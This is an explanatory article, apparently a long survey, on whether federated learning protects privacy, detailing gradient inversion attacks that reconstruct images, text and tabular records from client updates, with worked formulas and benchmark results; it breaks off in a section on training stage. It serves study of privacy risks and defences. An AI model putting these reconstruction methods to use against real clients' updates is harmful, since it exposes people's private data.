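# Does sharing only global model parameters protect privacy in federated learning, and what do secure aggregation and differential privacy add?

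## What is shared in federated learning, and who can see it?

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data held by many devices or organisations, without first gathering that data in one place. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a server. The server combines these results into an improved model and sends it back to the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method and its name at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Google has since used it for next-word prediction and emoji suggestions on Android phones, and Apple has used it for speech recognition in Siri. According to Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, hospitals have trained models on their medical records this way, and banks have trained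 fraud detectors.

In federated learning, private data such as messages, photographs and patient records stays with the clients, and they share only numbers computed from it. How well this protects privacy depends on which numbers are shared and who can read them. Two techniques can increase this protection. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' contributions but no single contribution. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change what the system releases, usually by adding random noise.

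### One round of training

A model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Even a small network that McMahan and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits had 1,663,370 of them. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. The gradient for a batch of examples determines the direction and relative size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the loss on that batch. The learning rate is a small number that scales each step.

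*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical training round. The server first selects a cohort of clients, for instance phones that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. These clients download the current global model, and each computes an update from its own data. The server collects and combines the updates, uses the result to change the global model, and starts the next round. In the phone setting, called cross-device, 50 to 5,000 devices take part in each round, and a model needs roughly 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. In the institutional setting, called cross-silo, there are usually 2 to 100 clients, such as hospitals or banks, and the same ones can take part in every round.

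The simplest protocol is FedSGD, short for federated stochastic gradient descent. Each client k computes one gradient gₖ and sends it to the server, which averages the gradients and takes one step:

w′ = w − η · Σₖ (nₖ/n) · gₖ

Here w is the old global model, w′ is the new one, and η is the learning rate. Client k holds nₖ of the cohort's n examples, so a client with 300 examples counts three times as much as one with 100.

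The clients could equally well take the step themselves. Each computes wₖ = w − η · gₖ and sends wₖ, a complete set of new parameters, and the server averages those:

w′ = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · wₖ

The new global model is the same, because the fractions nₖ/n add up to one. Federated averaging, or FedAvg, keeps this second formula and lets each client repeat the local step many times before it sends anything. A client that splits 600 examples into batches of 50 and goes through them all 20 times takes 240 steps, then uploads only its final parameters. The switch from sending gradients to sending parameters was a by-product of the algebra. McMahan and colleagues designed FedAvg to reduce communication, and it cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

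### Three meanings of "sharing only global parameters"

People who say that a federated system shares only model parameters may have quite different systems in mind.

"Sharing only global model parameters" may mean that clients upload updated weights instead of gradients, as in FedAvg. The server still receives each client's weights separately and can examine them.

They may mean that the server sees only the aggregate, the sum or average of a whole cohort's updates. Neither FedSGD nor FedAvg provides this, because the server does the averaging and so receives each client's update. Hiding the individual updates requires an extra mechanism such as secure aggregation, in which clients mask their updates so that only the sum is readable.

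Or they may mean that outsiders see only the finished model. This is true of many systems, but the server may still have inspected every update during training.

CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), a UK government briefing produced with the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes between input and output privacy. Input privacy protects the updates that go into the computation, while output privacy protects against leaks from the trained model itself. A system can have either one without the other, and uploading weights instead of gradients provides neither.

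### Subtracting the old model

The server has the old parameters because it sent them out. When a client returns new ones, the server takes the difference to get the client's update. In FedSGD, dividing that difference by the learning rate gives the client's gradient: gₖ = (w − wₖ)/η. If the server sent a parameter of 1.00 with a learning rate of 0.1 and got back 0.95, the client's gradient for that parameter was 0.5.

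In FedAvg, a client's update is the sum of all its local steps, so the server cannot read off the gradient of each step, but the update still depends on that client's data and nobody else's. In *Dealing Doubt*, a survey of gradient inversion (attacks that reconstruct training data from a gradient or an update), Shi, Kotevska and colleagues (2024) therefore count both gradients and parameter updates as revealing. McMahan and colleagues had already noted in a footnote that if a model represents text only by which words occur, and a client sends the gradient over all its local data, the non-zero entries show exactly which words the user has entered on the device.

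A client can also use subtraction to get information about the other clients' gradients. It receives the global model before and after the round, and it has its own gradient. Suppose a parameter goes from 1.00 to 0.97 with a learning rate of 0.1. The average gradient was (1.00 − 0.97)/0.1 = 0.3. If three clients took part with equal weight, their gradients summed to 0.9. A client whose own gradient was 0.1 can subtract it to get 0.8, so the other two averaged 0.4, but it cannot determine whether they were 0.3 and 0.5 or 0 and 0.8. With only two clients, the sum is 0.6, and subtracting 0.1 gives the other client's exact gradient, 0.5. The client can repeat this for every parameter in the model.

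Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, write the step for c clients, with G for the average gradient and g for the participant's own, as

R = (c · G − g)/(c − 1)

where R is the average gradient of everybody else. They use it as the starting point of an attack on text. Their derivation assumes a plain average and one raw gradient per client. They call the protocol FedAvg, but by the definitions above that is FedSGD. Where clients take several local steps, the same subtraction yields the others' combined update instead of their average gradient. Where the server weights clients by the size of their datasets, the participant also needs to know its own weight.

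The participant must also hold both versions of the global model. A hospital that takes part in every round has every version, but a phone, according to Avent and colleagues, will probably take part only once in training a given model. The phone gets the model as it stood before that round and may never see the next version, unless the server selects it again or the attacker controls other devices. Small groups of institutions are more exposed to this kind of subtraction because their members see successive models and each average combines fewer contributions.

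### Who sees what

Avent and colleagues classify possible attackers by where they have access to the system. To assess what shared parameters reveal, we need to distinguish a server that sees each update from one that sees only sums, because individual updates reveal far more. An honest-but-curious attacker follows the protocol but tries to learn from everything it receives, while a malicious attacker may also depart from the protocol.

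| Vantage point | What is visible | If honest-but-curious | If malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server that receives each update | Every global model and every client's contribution, in all rounds | Analyses each client's update separately | Can also alter the model it sends, so that the updates reveal more |
| Server that receives only the aggregate | Every global model and one sum per round | Analyses the sum | Can also alter the model, or add clients it controls, to make one client's share of the sum stand out |
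| Fellow client | The global models of the rounds it joins, and its own update | Subtracts its own part from the change in the model | Can also tamper with its part of the training |
| Outsider | The finished model, through its answers or its full parameters | Analyses the finished model | Does not apply, since an outsider has no part in the protocol |

Engineers and analysts inside the organisation can see less than the server but more than an outsider. They may see a series of intermediate models, or models from several training runs with different settings, and Avent and colleagues treat how much these staff should see as a separate design decision. RTAU's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), which is British regulatory guidance, includes similar distinctions in the risks organisations should assess. It covers attackers who observe gradients, watch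 the model change over time, see a single client's update or manipulate the model.

Protection at one of these points need not carry over to another. As Avent and colleagues point out, a system may hold up well against a malicious analyst but offer no protection against a malicious server. Papers also make incompatible assumptions about the attacker. *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) assumes a fully trusted server and a curious fellow client. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) assumes an honest-but-curious server that observes each client's gradients or weight changes. Protection against one of these attackers is therefore little evidence of protection against the other. In *SoK* (2025), Carletti, Foggia and colleagues reviewed 107 publications on gradient inversion, distinguished eight threat models and found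 that the central server was the main attacker considered.

Researchers disagree about how seriously to take the threat of a malicious server. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* sets it aside, partly on the grounds that clients can detect the manipulations by inspecting the model or the gradients. Carletti and colleagues report that detectability once made such attacks look impractical, but that newer attacks change the model in ways that are hard to notice. Detection also requires someone to do the checking. Daly and colleagues write that under Google's earlier system, device owners could, with substantial effort, inspect the software on their own phones, but could not verify what ran on the server.

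The boundary between the two kinds of attacker is also not always clear. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song et al., 2018) describes a participant that trains its local copy of the model on an additional task of its own choosing, so that the shared model learns to separate data with some trait from data without it. The other clients' updates then reveal the trait more clearly. This attacker influences the training, yet it counts as honest-but-curious in the cryptographic sense, because it sends only well-formed messages and the cryptographic definition does not limit what a party inputs to a protocol.

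### What an attacker may try to learn

Reconstruction means recovering the training data itself, such as a photograph or a sentence, from a gradient, an update or a model.

CDEI gives as an early example of reconstruction an attack by Hitaj and colleagues, who trained a second model to produce images of handwritten digits from the updates. Melis and colleagues object that this does not reconstruct training inputs. Handwritten 9s look much alike, so a generated 9 will resemble the training images even if the attacker has learned nothing about those particular images. They know of no evidence that the method can distinguish a training image from other images in its class. Their objection seems right, because an image should count as a reconstruction only if it matches a specific training example more closely than it matches other examples of the same kind.

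Membership inference means determining whether a particular record, or a particular person's data, was in the training set. The attacker already has the record and wants to learn only whether it was included. Even this can be harmful. NIST (2025) gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where being in the dataset reveals the diagnosis.

Property inference means learning a trait of a client's data without recovering any single record. The trait may have nothing to do with the model's purpose. Melis and colleagues used the updates of a gender classifier to infer whether the people in another participant's photographs wore glasses, and when during training a certain person began to appear in those photographs.

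### What keeping the data local achieves

The basic arrangement still has some privacy benefits. *Federated Learning* (2025), a European Union briefing on data protection, credits it with data minimisation, since clients send parameters or updates instead of whole datasets. The arrangement also removes the central store, so a single breach is very unlikely to expose everybody's training data. An organisation that never receives the raw records will find it harder to reuse them for another purpose. The server can also discard each update immediately after applying it, whereas a company that trains centrally must keep the data at least until training ends.

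An update can never contain more information about the training data than the data itself, by the data processing inequality, and McMahan and colleagues expect it to contain much less. The theorem does not, however, rule out an update that reveals the entire dataset. How much a given update reveals depends on the model, the batch and the number of local steps. The European Union's briefing describes reconstruction as difficult, and in most cases perhaps impossible, but warns against assuming that the exchanged data is anonymous. Avent and colleagues write that federated learning without further protection offers "no formal guarantee of privacy".

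Google no longer defines federated learning by where the data is kept. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly et al., 2024) proposed a definition based on privacy principles, and in the system it describes, phones upload their raw training data in encrypted form. Only approved programs can decrypt the data, inside trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated areas of a computer that can prove what code they run. In 2019, Avent and colleagues, including two who later co-wrote the 2024 paper, had strongly advised against sending raw examples to such hardware when clients could send gradients, because an attacker would learn less from gradients if the hardware's protection failed.

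## How can training data be recovered from one client's update?

Training data is easiest to recover when the server receives one client's gradient from a single training step, as in FedSGD. The server already has the parameters the client used to compute the gradient, so only the data and labels are unknown. An honest-but-curious server can often reconstruct them, although this is harder when the client takes several local steps or the server sees only the sum of many clients' updates.

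### Reading a record from a linear layer

In a fully connected layer, also called a linear layer, each neuron multiplies every input value by a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more parameter, the bias. For an input with two values, the neuron computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The weights and the bias affect the loss L only through z. Let e be the output error, the rate at which the loss changes as z changes. If w₁ rises by a tiny amount, z rises by x₁ times that amount. If b rises by a tiny amount, z rises by exactly that amount. So the gradient for each weight is the error times the input, and the gradient for the bias is the error alone:

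∂L/∂w₁ = e · x₁, ∂L/∂w₂ = e · x₂, ∂L/∂b = e

Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient cancels the error e and leaves the input. For example, record A has values (0.2, 0.9) and an error of −0.5. The client sends weight gradients of (−0.10, −0.45) and a bias gradient of −0.5, and the server divides the first by the second to get (0.2, 0.9). The server does not need the label, and the other layers do not affect the result.

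The division fails only when the error is zero. A zero error is common in networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces every negative z with zero. If a record makes z negative at some neuron, small changes to that neuron's weights do not affect the loss, so all its gradients are zero. But a layer usually has hundreds or thousands of neurons, and the server needs only one with a non-zero error.

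*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proved that a single input to any fully connected layer can be computed this way, wherever the layer sits in the network. If the network has only fully connected layers, the first layer's input is the record itself. Image classifiers usually start with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and end with a fully connected layer. At that layer, the division gives the server the features that earlier layers computed from the image, which contain some information about it but are not its pixels.

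Batches cause a second difficulty. Suppose the client also has record B, with values (0.6, 0.1) and an error of 0.3 at the same neuron. On its own, B would give weight gradients of (0.18, 0.03) and a bias gradient of 0.3. The two records together give (0.08, −0.42) and −0.2, and the ratio is (−0.4, 2.1), which matches neither record. (Averaging instead of adding would halve all three numbers and leave the ratio unchanged.)

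The ratio is still a mixture of the two records, 2.5 times A minus 1.5 times B. Each record's share is its error divided by the sum of the errors. Because errors can have opposite signs, shares can be negative or greater than one, and the result can fall outside the range of real data. If the values were pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, the server could detect that 2.1 was wrong. It could not separate the records using this neuron alone, but other neurons mix them in different proportions, and the attacks on batches exploit this.

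### Searching for data that gives the same gradient

A more general approach, called gradient matching, also works when the first layer is not fully connected. The server makes up some data, computes the gradient that this data would produce in its own copy of the model, and compares the result with the gradient the client sent. It then adjusts the made-up data to shrink the difference, and repeats the process. Unlike in ordinary training, the parameters stay fixed while the data changes.

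Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced the method. They started from random noise for both the input x′ and the label y′, and minimised the squared distance between the two gradients:

minimise over x′ and y′: ‖g(x′, y′) − g‖²

where g is the client's gradient and g(x′, y′) is the gradient of the made-up data. They recovered digits, photographs of objects and faces with only a few stray pixels. For text, they searched for embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents words, and then looked up the nearest word to each. After 30 steps, three sentences from a conference website were almost completely readable.

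These conditions favoured the attack. All the networks had random, untrained weights, and Zhu and colleagues replaced ReLU in their image network with a smoother function because the search needs second derivatives. The search was slower for batches of several records, and they suspected that this was because the records could be recovered in any order. Eight records have 40,320 possible orders, all equally good solutions, and nothing steers the search towards one of them. Changing one made-up record at a time helped.

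*iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) shows that when the batch is a single record, the server can read the label directly from the gradient of the last layer and has to search only for the input. In a standard classifier, the output error for each class is the probability the model gave it, minus one if the class is correct. The error is therefore negative for the correct class and positive for all others. Each class's weight gradient is its error times the same features, so the correct class is the one whose gradient points in the opposite direction from the rest.

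Geiping and colleagues took the attack to trained, realistic networks. They argued that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how well the model already handles an example, while its direction has more to do with the content. So they compared directions, using the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and added an image prior, a term that favours inputs that look like natural images:

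minimise over x′: 1 − cos(g(x′, y), g) + α · TV(x′)

TV stands for total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Random speckle has a much higher total variation than a photograph. The number α sets how much weight total variation gets.

The attack uses a prior because quite different images can have similar gradients, especially in a trained model, where gradients are small. The prior favours the candidate that looks most like a photograph, but it contributed little in this attack. Geiping and colleagues measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is given in decibels and is higher for closer copies. On ten small images and a trained network, the full method scored 20.1 decibels, and 20.0 without the total variation prior. Going back to the squared distance lowered the score to 15.1, and going back to the older search algorithm lowered it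 to 5.1.

Later attackers have used much stronger priors. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of attacks in which a generative model produces the candidate images, and the attacker adjusts that model until the images' gradient matches the observed one. A strong prior can make an incorrect reconstruction look convincing. Geiping and colleagues noticed that, even with total variation as the only prior, reconstructions from trained networks drifted towards what was typical of the class. A capercaillie, for instance, came out with bluer feathers than the real bird had. Such details come from the network's earlier training data and reveal nothing about the client's picture.

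Results also varied widely between images. Two photographs of fish were reconstructed clearly from the gradients of a trained 152-layer network, while a black swan was almost unrecognisable. Most reconstructions from the averaged gradient of 100 images were unrecognisable, but a few still showed what was in the picture. Images with the same label are a particular problem for this kind of search. According to *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025), their gradients point in similar directions, so comparing directions does little to distinguish them.

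Gradient matching also doesn't guarantee that the server recovers the client's data. Even if the search ends with only a small difference between the gradients, the server may have found other data that fits. Since 2024, researchers have increasingly turned to methods that compute the data exactly and in some cases confirm that it is correct.

### Testing which words fit the gradient

Text is hard to search for because it is discrete, so a guess can't be shifted gradually from one word to another the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) takes advantage of this discreteness. A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has about 50,000 tokens, which is few enough to test every one.

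The test uses the linear-layer result again. A transformer, the standard design for language models, represents each token as an embedding of d numbers, where d is the model's hidden dimension. Its attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, begin by multiplying these embeddings by weight matrices. If Z is the matrix of all the embeddings in the batch, one row per token, and E holds the corresponding output errors, then the gradient of such a weight matrix is

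G = Zᵀ · E

Every column of G is a weighted sum of the embeddings of the client's tokens. If there are fewer than d tokens, the columns span only a subspace of the d-dimensional space, so the gradient has low rank. Petrov and colleagues proved that this subspace is exactly the one that the client's embeddings span, provided that E has full rank. A random vector has zero probability of lying in it. So the server measures how far the embedding of each token in the vocabulary lies from the subspace, and keeps the tokens whose distance is practically zero.

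Suppose embeddings had only three coordinates and the client's text had two tokens, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Every linear combination of these has zero as its third coordinate, and so does every column of the gradient. The server can therefore rule out a token with the embedding (0.3, 0.5, 0.8). If the client adds a third token, (0, 1, 1), linear combinations of the three embeddings can reach every point in the space, so the server can no longer rule out any token in the vocabulary.

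The same happens in a real model once the total number of tokens in the batch exceeds the hidden dimension. A few long documents can reach that limit as quickly as many short sentences.

Once the server knows the tokens, it finds their order by applying the same test to the second attention layer. In models that generate text from left to right, this layer's input at a given position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The server can therefore take a correct opening, try each possible next token, keep those that pass, and continue until the sentence ends. In one GPT-2 batch with 32 sequences and 391 tokens, the first layer left fewer than 300 candidates for the opening tokens, and the second layer narrowed them to the correct 32.

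Petrov and colleagues scored the results with ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in single words, with 100 for a perfect match. On GPT-2, which has a hidden dimension of 768, the attack scored 98.0 on film reviews with a batch of 32 but only 2.8 with a batch of 64. On a collection of other short sentences, it was still perfect at 64 and fell to 30.3 at 128. On Llama-2 7B, a larger model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, it scored 99.7 on batches of 128 film reviews. Bigger models can therefore leak more text from a single gradient. The drop on film reviews with GPT-2 was abrupt, although the paper describes the attack as weakening only gradually beyond the limit.

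The attack works less well on encoder models such as BERT. Each token's representation in these models depends on the whole sentence, including later tokens, so the server has to try whole sequences instead of building a sentence one token at a time. On film reviews, the attack's score against BERT was perfect for a single review but fell to 37.1 for a batch of eight.

Two attacks from 2026 partly overcome these limits. Li and Li (2026) observed in *SOMP* that as the gradient approaches full rank, *DAGER* merges sentences with similar openings or repeats plausible words. Their attack uses the subspace test only to rank tokens. It examines the gradient of each attention head (a part of the attention layer) separately, then assembles candidate sentences, partly by using a language model to favor fluent text. Finally, it computes each candidate's gradient and looks for a small set of sentences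 whose gradients add up to the one the client sent. The attack recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128, but it does not guarantee exact recovery. The token limit therefore applies only to one exact test, and a client that exceeds it is not necessarily safe.

The original test also needs a sharp threshold between zero and non-zero distance, which rounding or added noise can blur. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by letting the embeddings vary freely and moving them towards the subspace step by step, as in gradient matching. For encoder models, it also required the recovered embeddings to account for the whole gradient, because the search otherwise tended to find the same token repeatedly. The attack reached a ROUGE-1 score of 60 on encoder batches of 16 sequences.

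### Separating the records in a batch

Images and measurements have no vocabulary to test against. The gradient of a linear layer is still the product of two matrices, the errors and the inputs, and it still has low rank when the batch is small. But infinitely many pairs of matrices multiply to the same gradient, just as 12 is both 3 times 4 and 2 times 6, so the product alone does not determine its factors.

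In a ReLU network, an attacker can recognise the correct factorisation by its zeros. Each neuron is inactive for roughly half of the records, so about half of the true errors are exactly zero. A wrong factorisation mixes the errors of different records, and almost all the zeros disappear. The 2024 attack SPEAR used this by guessing which entries were zero, but its running time grew exponentially with the batch size, and 24 records already took too long. *SPEAR++* (Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) replaced the guessing with dictionary learning, a family of techniques that split data into sparse combinations of unknown building blocks. The number of zeros is a poor guide for a step-by-step search, so the new attack minimised the sum of the absolute values instead, starting from a million random points.

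They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with a passive server and a fully connected ReLU network. They counted a batch as recovered only when the reconstructed images were virtually identical to the originals. With 1,000 neurons per layer, the attack recovered every batch of 65 images, 41% of the batches of 100 and none of the batches of 150. With 4,000 neurons per layer, it recovered every batch of 150 and 7% of the batches of 210. A different search algorithm raised the 7% to 77%. As with text, a wider model exposes larger batches. The method requires the batch to be smaller than both the width of the layer and the number of values in each record. Batches of photographs easily meet the second condition, but batches from a table with a few dozen columns often do not.

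Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recover records more directly. In a large layer, some neurons may be active for just one record in the batch. The gradients at such a neuron come from that record alone, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the record. Earlier attacks stopped there, but Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi subtract the record's contribution from the whole gradient and then search again for neurons with only one record left.

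In the earlier example with records A and B, if a second neuron is active only for A, its ratio gives A, which is (0.2, 0.9). The server runs A through its own copy of the model and finds that A contributed (−0.10, −0.45) and −0.5 to the first neuron, where the two records were mixed. The client had sent (0.08, −0.42) and −0.2 for that neuron. Subtracting A's contribution leaves (0.18, 0.03) and 0.3, and their ratio is (0.6, 0.1), which is B. In a larger batch, each record the server removes can leave another one alone at some neuron, and the process continues until no neuron has exactly one unrecovered record.

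The server has to check each candidate record before subtracting its contribution, because subtracting a wrong record would corrupt every later step. It also needs the record's label to compute that contribution. To check the candidate and find its label, the server tries every possible label and compares the bias gradient that the candidate would produce with the one that the client sent. The correct label gives an exact match for a genuine record, but no label does for a mixture of records.

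The subtraction overcomes a geometric limit on earlier attacks. A neuron divides the space of possible records with a flat boundary and is active on one side. A record surrounded by others can never be alone on its side of the boundary, so an attack that only recovers isolated records will miss it. Once the server subtracts the outer records, some of the inner ones become outer ones and can be isolated.

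Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested the passive attack on a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons and random weights, using one FedSGD step. The share of records recovered depended heavily on the data:

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
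| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS (smartphone motion sensors) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The process can start only if some neurons are rarely active. Unusual records tend to activate those neurons, so the server recovers them first. In one batch of 256 images, it recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 in successive passes, 61 in total, before getting stuck. Most of these 61 were darker than the others or atypical in some other way. An average recovery rate can therefore hide a much higher risk for people whose data is unusual.

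The paper puts the limit of *SPEAR++* at about 65 records for a network of the same width. This understates the attack, which fully recovered 41% of the batches of 100. The results are hard to compare directly because one paper counts complete batches and the other counts records. Both sets of results come from networks made of fully connected layers. Peeling requires a fully connected first layer, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave convolutional first layers to future work. *SPEAR++* can attack a fully connected layer deeper in the network, but there it recovers only features, and the server needs a further, approximate attack to turn them into data.

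### Checking guesses about tabular data

Diana and colleagues set out to show that an attacker can tell correctly reconstructed rows of tabular data from false ones. This is harder than checking a photograph, where errors are usually visible, because a row with someone's age, working hours and income can look plausible even if it mixes three people. Some people think tabular data is less at risk for this reason. Diana and colleagues' attack assumes a malicious server that changes the model's parameters over several rounds, and a client that computes its gradient on its entire dataset in each round.

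The server gives all neurons in the first layer the same weights but different biases. The neurons' boundaries are then parallel and divide the space of possible records into slices. Two neighbouring neurons are active for the same records, except for those in the slice between them. After rescaling, the server subtracts one neuron's gradient from the other's, which leaves only the contribution of the records in that slice. If the result is zero, the slice is empty and the server can ignore it. In the next round, it divides the remaining slices into thinner ones.

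To confirm that a record is alone in a slice, the server compares results from successive rounds. The last layer's parameters and the proportions in which records mix both change between rounds. A slice with one record gives a multiple of that record every time, while two records in the same slice give a mixture that points in a new direction in the next round. The server checks whether the earlier result for a slice is a combination of the results for its thinner parts. If it is, each non-empty part contains exactly one record, with probability 1 under the paper's assumptions. Dividing each part's result by the matching difference in the bias gradients then gives the record's exact values.

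Diana and colleagues tested the attack on US census records, using a client with 2,048 records and a network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer. The server recovered all 2,048 records in 11 rounds, with no false ones, and could verify them all by the twelfth. The best earlier attack of this type needed 20 rounds, even when given a setting that a real attacker would not know. After four rounds, it had found nearly 1,000 true records and about 430 false ones, and the attacker could not tell them apart.

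## Do ordinary training conditions prevent reconstruction?

Most attacks described so far start from the exact gradient of a single training step. In FedAvg, clients usually take several steps and send only the total change in their parameters. They may also train on larger images, use bigger models or compress what they send. Two USENIX Security 2025 papers disagree about whether these conditions protect clients from a server that sees their individual updates. In *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2025) concluded that gradient inversion is "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) still reconstructed some of the clients' medical images under typical settings collected from published projects. Both papers assume an honest-but-curious server and test attacks on images.

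### How extra local steps blur the gradient

Suppose a client takes three steps on the same batch with a learning rate of 0.1, and the gradients for one parameter are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.33. The parameter falls by 0.123 in total. The server can divide this by the learning rate to get 1.23, and by the number of steps to get an average gradient of 0.41. But ordinary gradient matching uses the parameters that the server sent out, and there the gradient was 0.50. The client computed the other two gradients with intermediate parameters that the server never saw. For the whole model,

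(w₀ − w₃)/η = g(w₀) + g(w₁) + g(w₂)

and only the first term is the gradient that the attack needs. Du and colleagues treat the other terms as error. For a fully connected network, they derived an approximate formula in which the reconstruction error grows as these terms accumulate. The formula assumes that the server treats the whole update as one gradient, so it does not limit an attacker who takes the intermediate steps into account.

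The amount of blurring also depends on how far the parameters move. With a very small learning rate, w₁ and w₂ are almost the same as w₀, so the three gradients are almost equal and their average is close to the one the server would use for reconstruction. The number of local steps is therefore a poor guide to protection unless the learning rate is also known.

Du and colleagues measured the effect on an 18-layer image network using two attacks. One adjusts the pixels directly, with total variation as a prior, and the other adjusts the input to an image generator. The client trained repeatedly on a single batch of either four images from CIFAR-10 or eight from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The scores below are LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which measures the difference between the features that a trained neural network extracts from two images. Identical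 images score zero.

| Local steps | CIFAR-10, pixels | CIFAR-10, generator | CIFAR-100, pixels | CIFAR-100, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0189 | 0.0750 | 0.0049 | 0.0288 |
| 2 | 0.1231 | 0.0952 | 0.0404 | 0.0630 |
| 4 | 0.1499 | 0.1554 | 0.1165 | 0.1205 |
| 6 | 0.1921 | 0.1607 | 0.1653 | 0.1514 |
| 8 | 0.2522 | 0.1984 | 0.2268 | 0.1852 |

Du and colleagues count anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. By that standard, two steps were enough to defeat the pixel attack on CIFAR-10, and four steps defeated both attacks on both datasets.

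Clients normally use a different batch for each step. When Du and colleagues tested this, the reconstruction error passed 0.1 by the fourth batch on CIFAR-10 and by the sixth on CIFAR-100. Knowing the client's batch size and other settings barely helped the server. After ten batches, the error on CIFAR-10 was about 0.14 with or without that knowledge. Du and colleagues stopped at ten batches but argue that real clients, with thousands of examples each, would take many more steps and be even harder to attack.

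### What a threshold of 0.1 can show

Du and colleagues also scored images one by one to justify the threshold. They counted an image as leaked if its LPIPS was below 0.1 and its PSNR was above 18 decibels. In batches of five, the pixel attack had an average LPIPS of 0.0338, and 67% of the images leaked. In batches of 50, the average was 0.1167, and no images leaked.

The average is less informative near the threshold of 0.1. In batches of 20, it was 0.0932 and only 4% of the images leaked, yet the attack had a 47.5% chance of recovering the most vulnerable image in the batch. With the generator attack on batches of 100, the average was 0.1321, but that chance was still 8.75%. An average above 0.1 therefore means these attacks failed on most images, but one client's photograph may still have leaked. The check is also partly circular, since the test for each image uses the same cutoff.

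LPIPS measures visual similarity, which is only loosely related to privacy. It can overstate a leak. Du and colleagues show reconstructed clocks with the right outline but no readable time, and other pictures that kept the background but lost the text and numbers. LPIPS can also understate a leak, because a distorted image may still reveal a diagnosis or a person's presence. The threshold is reasonable for comparing attacks within one experiment, but a score above it does not establish that an image is private.

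### More pixels than parameters

Each parameter's gradient gives the server one equation, and each pixel value is an unknown. Du and colleagues argue that if there are more unknowns than equations, another input produces the same gradient. Similarly, x + y = 10 does not determine x and y.

Fan and colleagues reply that the equations usually far outnumber the unknowns. Their ten-layer network for handwritten digits has 4,902,090 parameters, while a batch of 128 digits has only 100,352 pixel values, so there are more than 48 equations per unknown. This makes a unique solution likely but does not prove it, since many equations may be redundant. Fan and colleagues can guarantee uniqueness only for a single input to a network that starts with fully connected layers.

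Fan and colleagues also tested whether earlier attacks had failed by finding a different solution. On small images, the attack from *iDLG* stopped at a gradient distance of about 0.15 to 0.2. Adding noise that changed the true image's pixel values by 16 on a scale of 255 moved the gradient by less than 0.1. The attack's noisy reconstructions were therefore the result of a search that stopped too early, not alternative solutions. Restarting the search from other points did not help.

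For large photographs, the count can support Du and colleagues' argument. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so 33 such images have more values in total than that ten-layer network has parameters. But Fan and colleagues attacked batches of 64 skin photographs at this resolution, with roughly twice as many values as parameters, and their reconstructions averaged 22.2 decibels. They rate 20 decibels or more as very high risk, meaning that an attacker can recognise the content of nearly all images. Even when other solutions exist, they might differ from the original only in details too faint to see, and a prior can rule out candidates that do not look like photographs.

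Larger images and batches make the search harder. Du and colleagues found that one-step attacks worked well on images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels and batches of fewer than 30. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, by Guo, Wang and colleagues, derives an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the number of pixel values in the batch. Doubling the images' height and width therefore doubles the bound, while doubling the batch size raises it by about 41%. But the derivation assumes that the search has a single minimum, which is rarely true for neural networks. An upper bound also only limits how large the attacker's error can be, so it cannot prove that large images are safe.

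### Training stage and architecture

Attacks usually work best early in training. Du and colleagues trained nine image networks for 100 rounds and attacked them during training with Geiping and colleagues' 2020 method. For one network, VGG-11, reconstruction quality fell below 10 decibels after about 15 rounds and stayed there. A stronger attack by Fan and colleagues narrows the gap between untrained and trained networks. On tissue images in the first round, it scored 19.6 decibels when the network had random weights and 17.7 when it had pre-trained ones.

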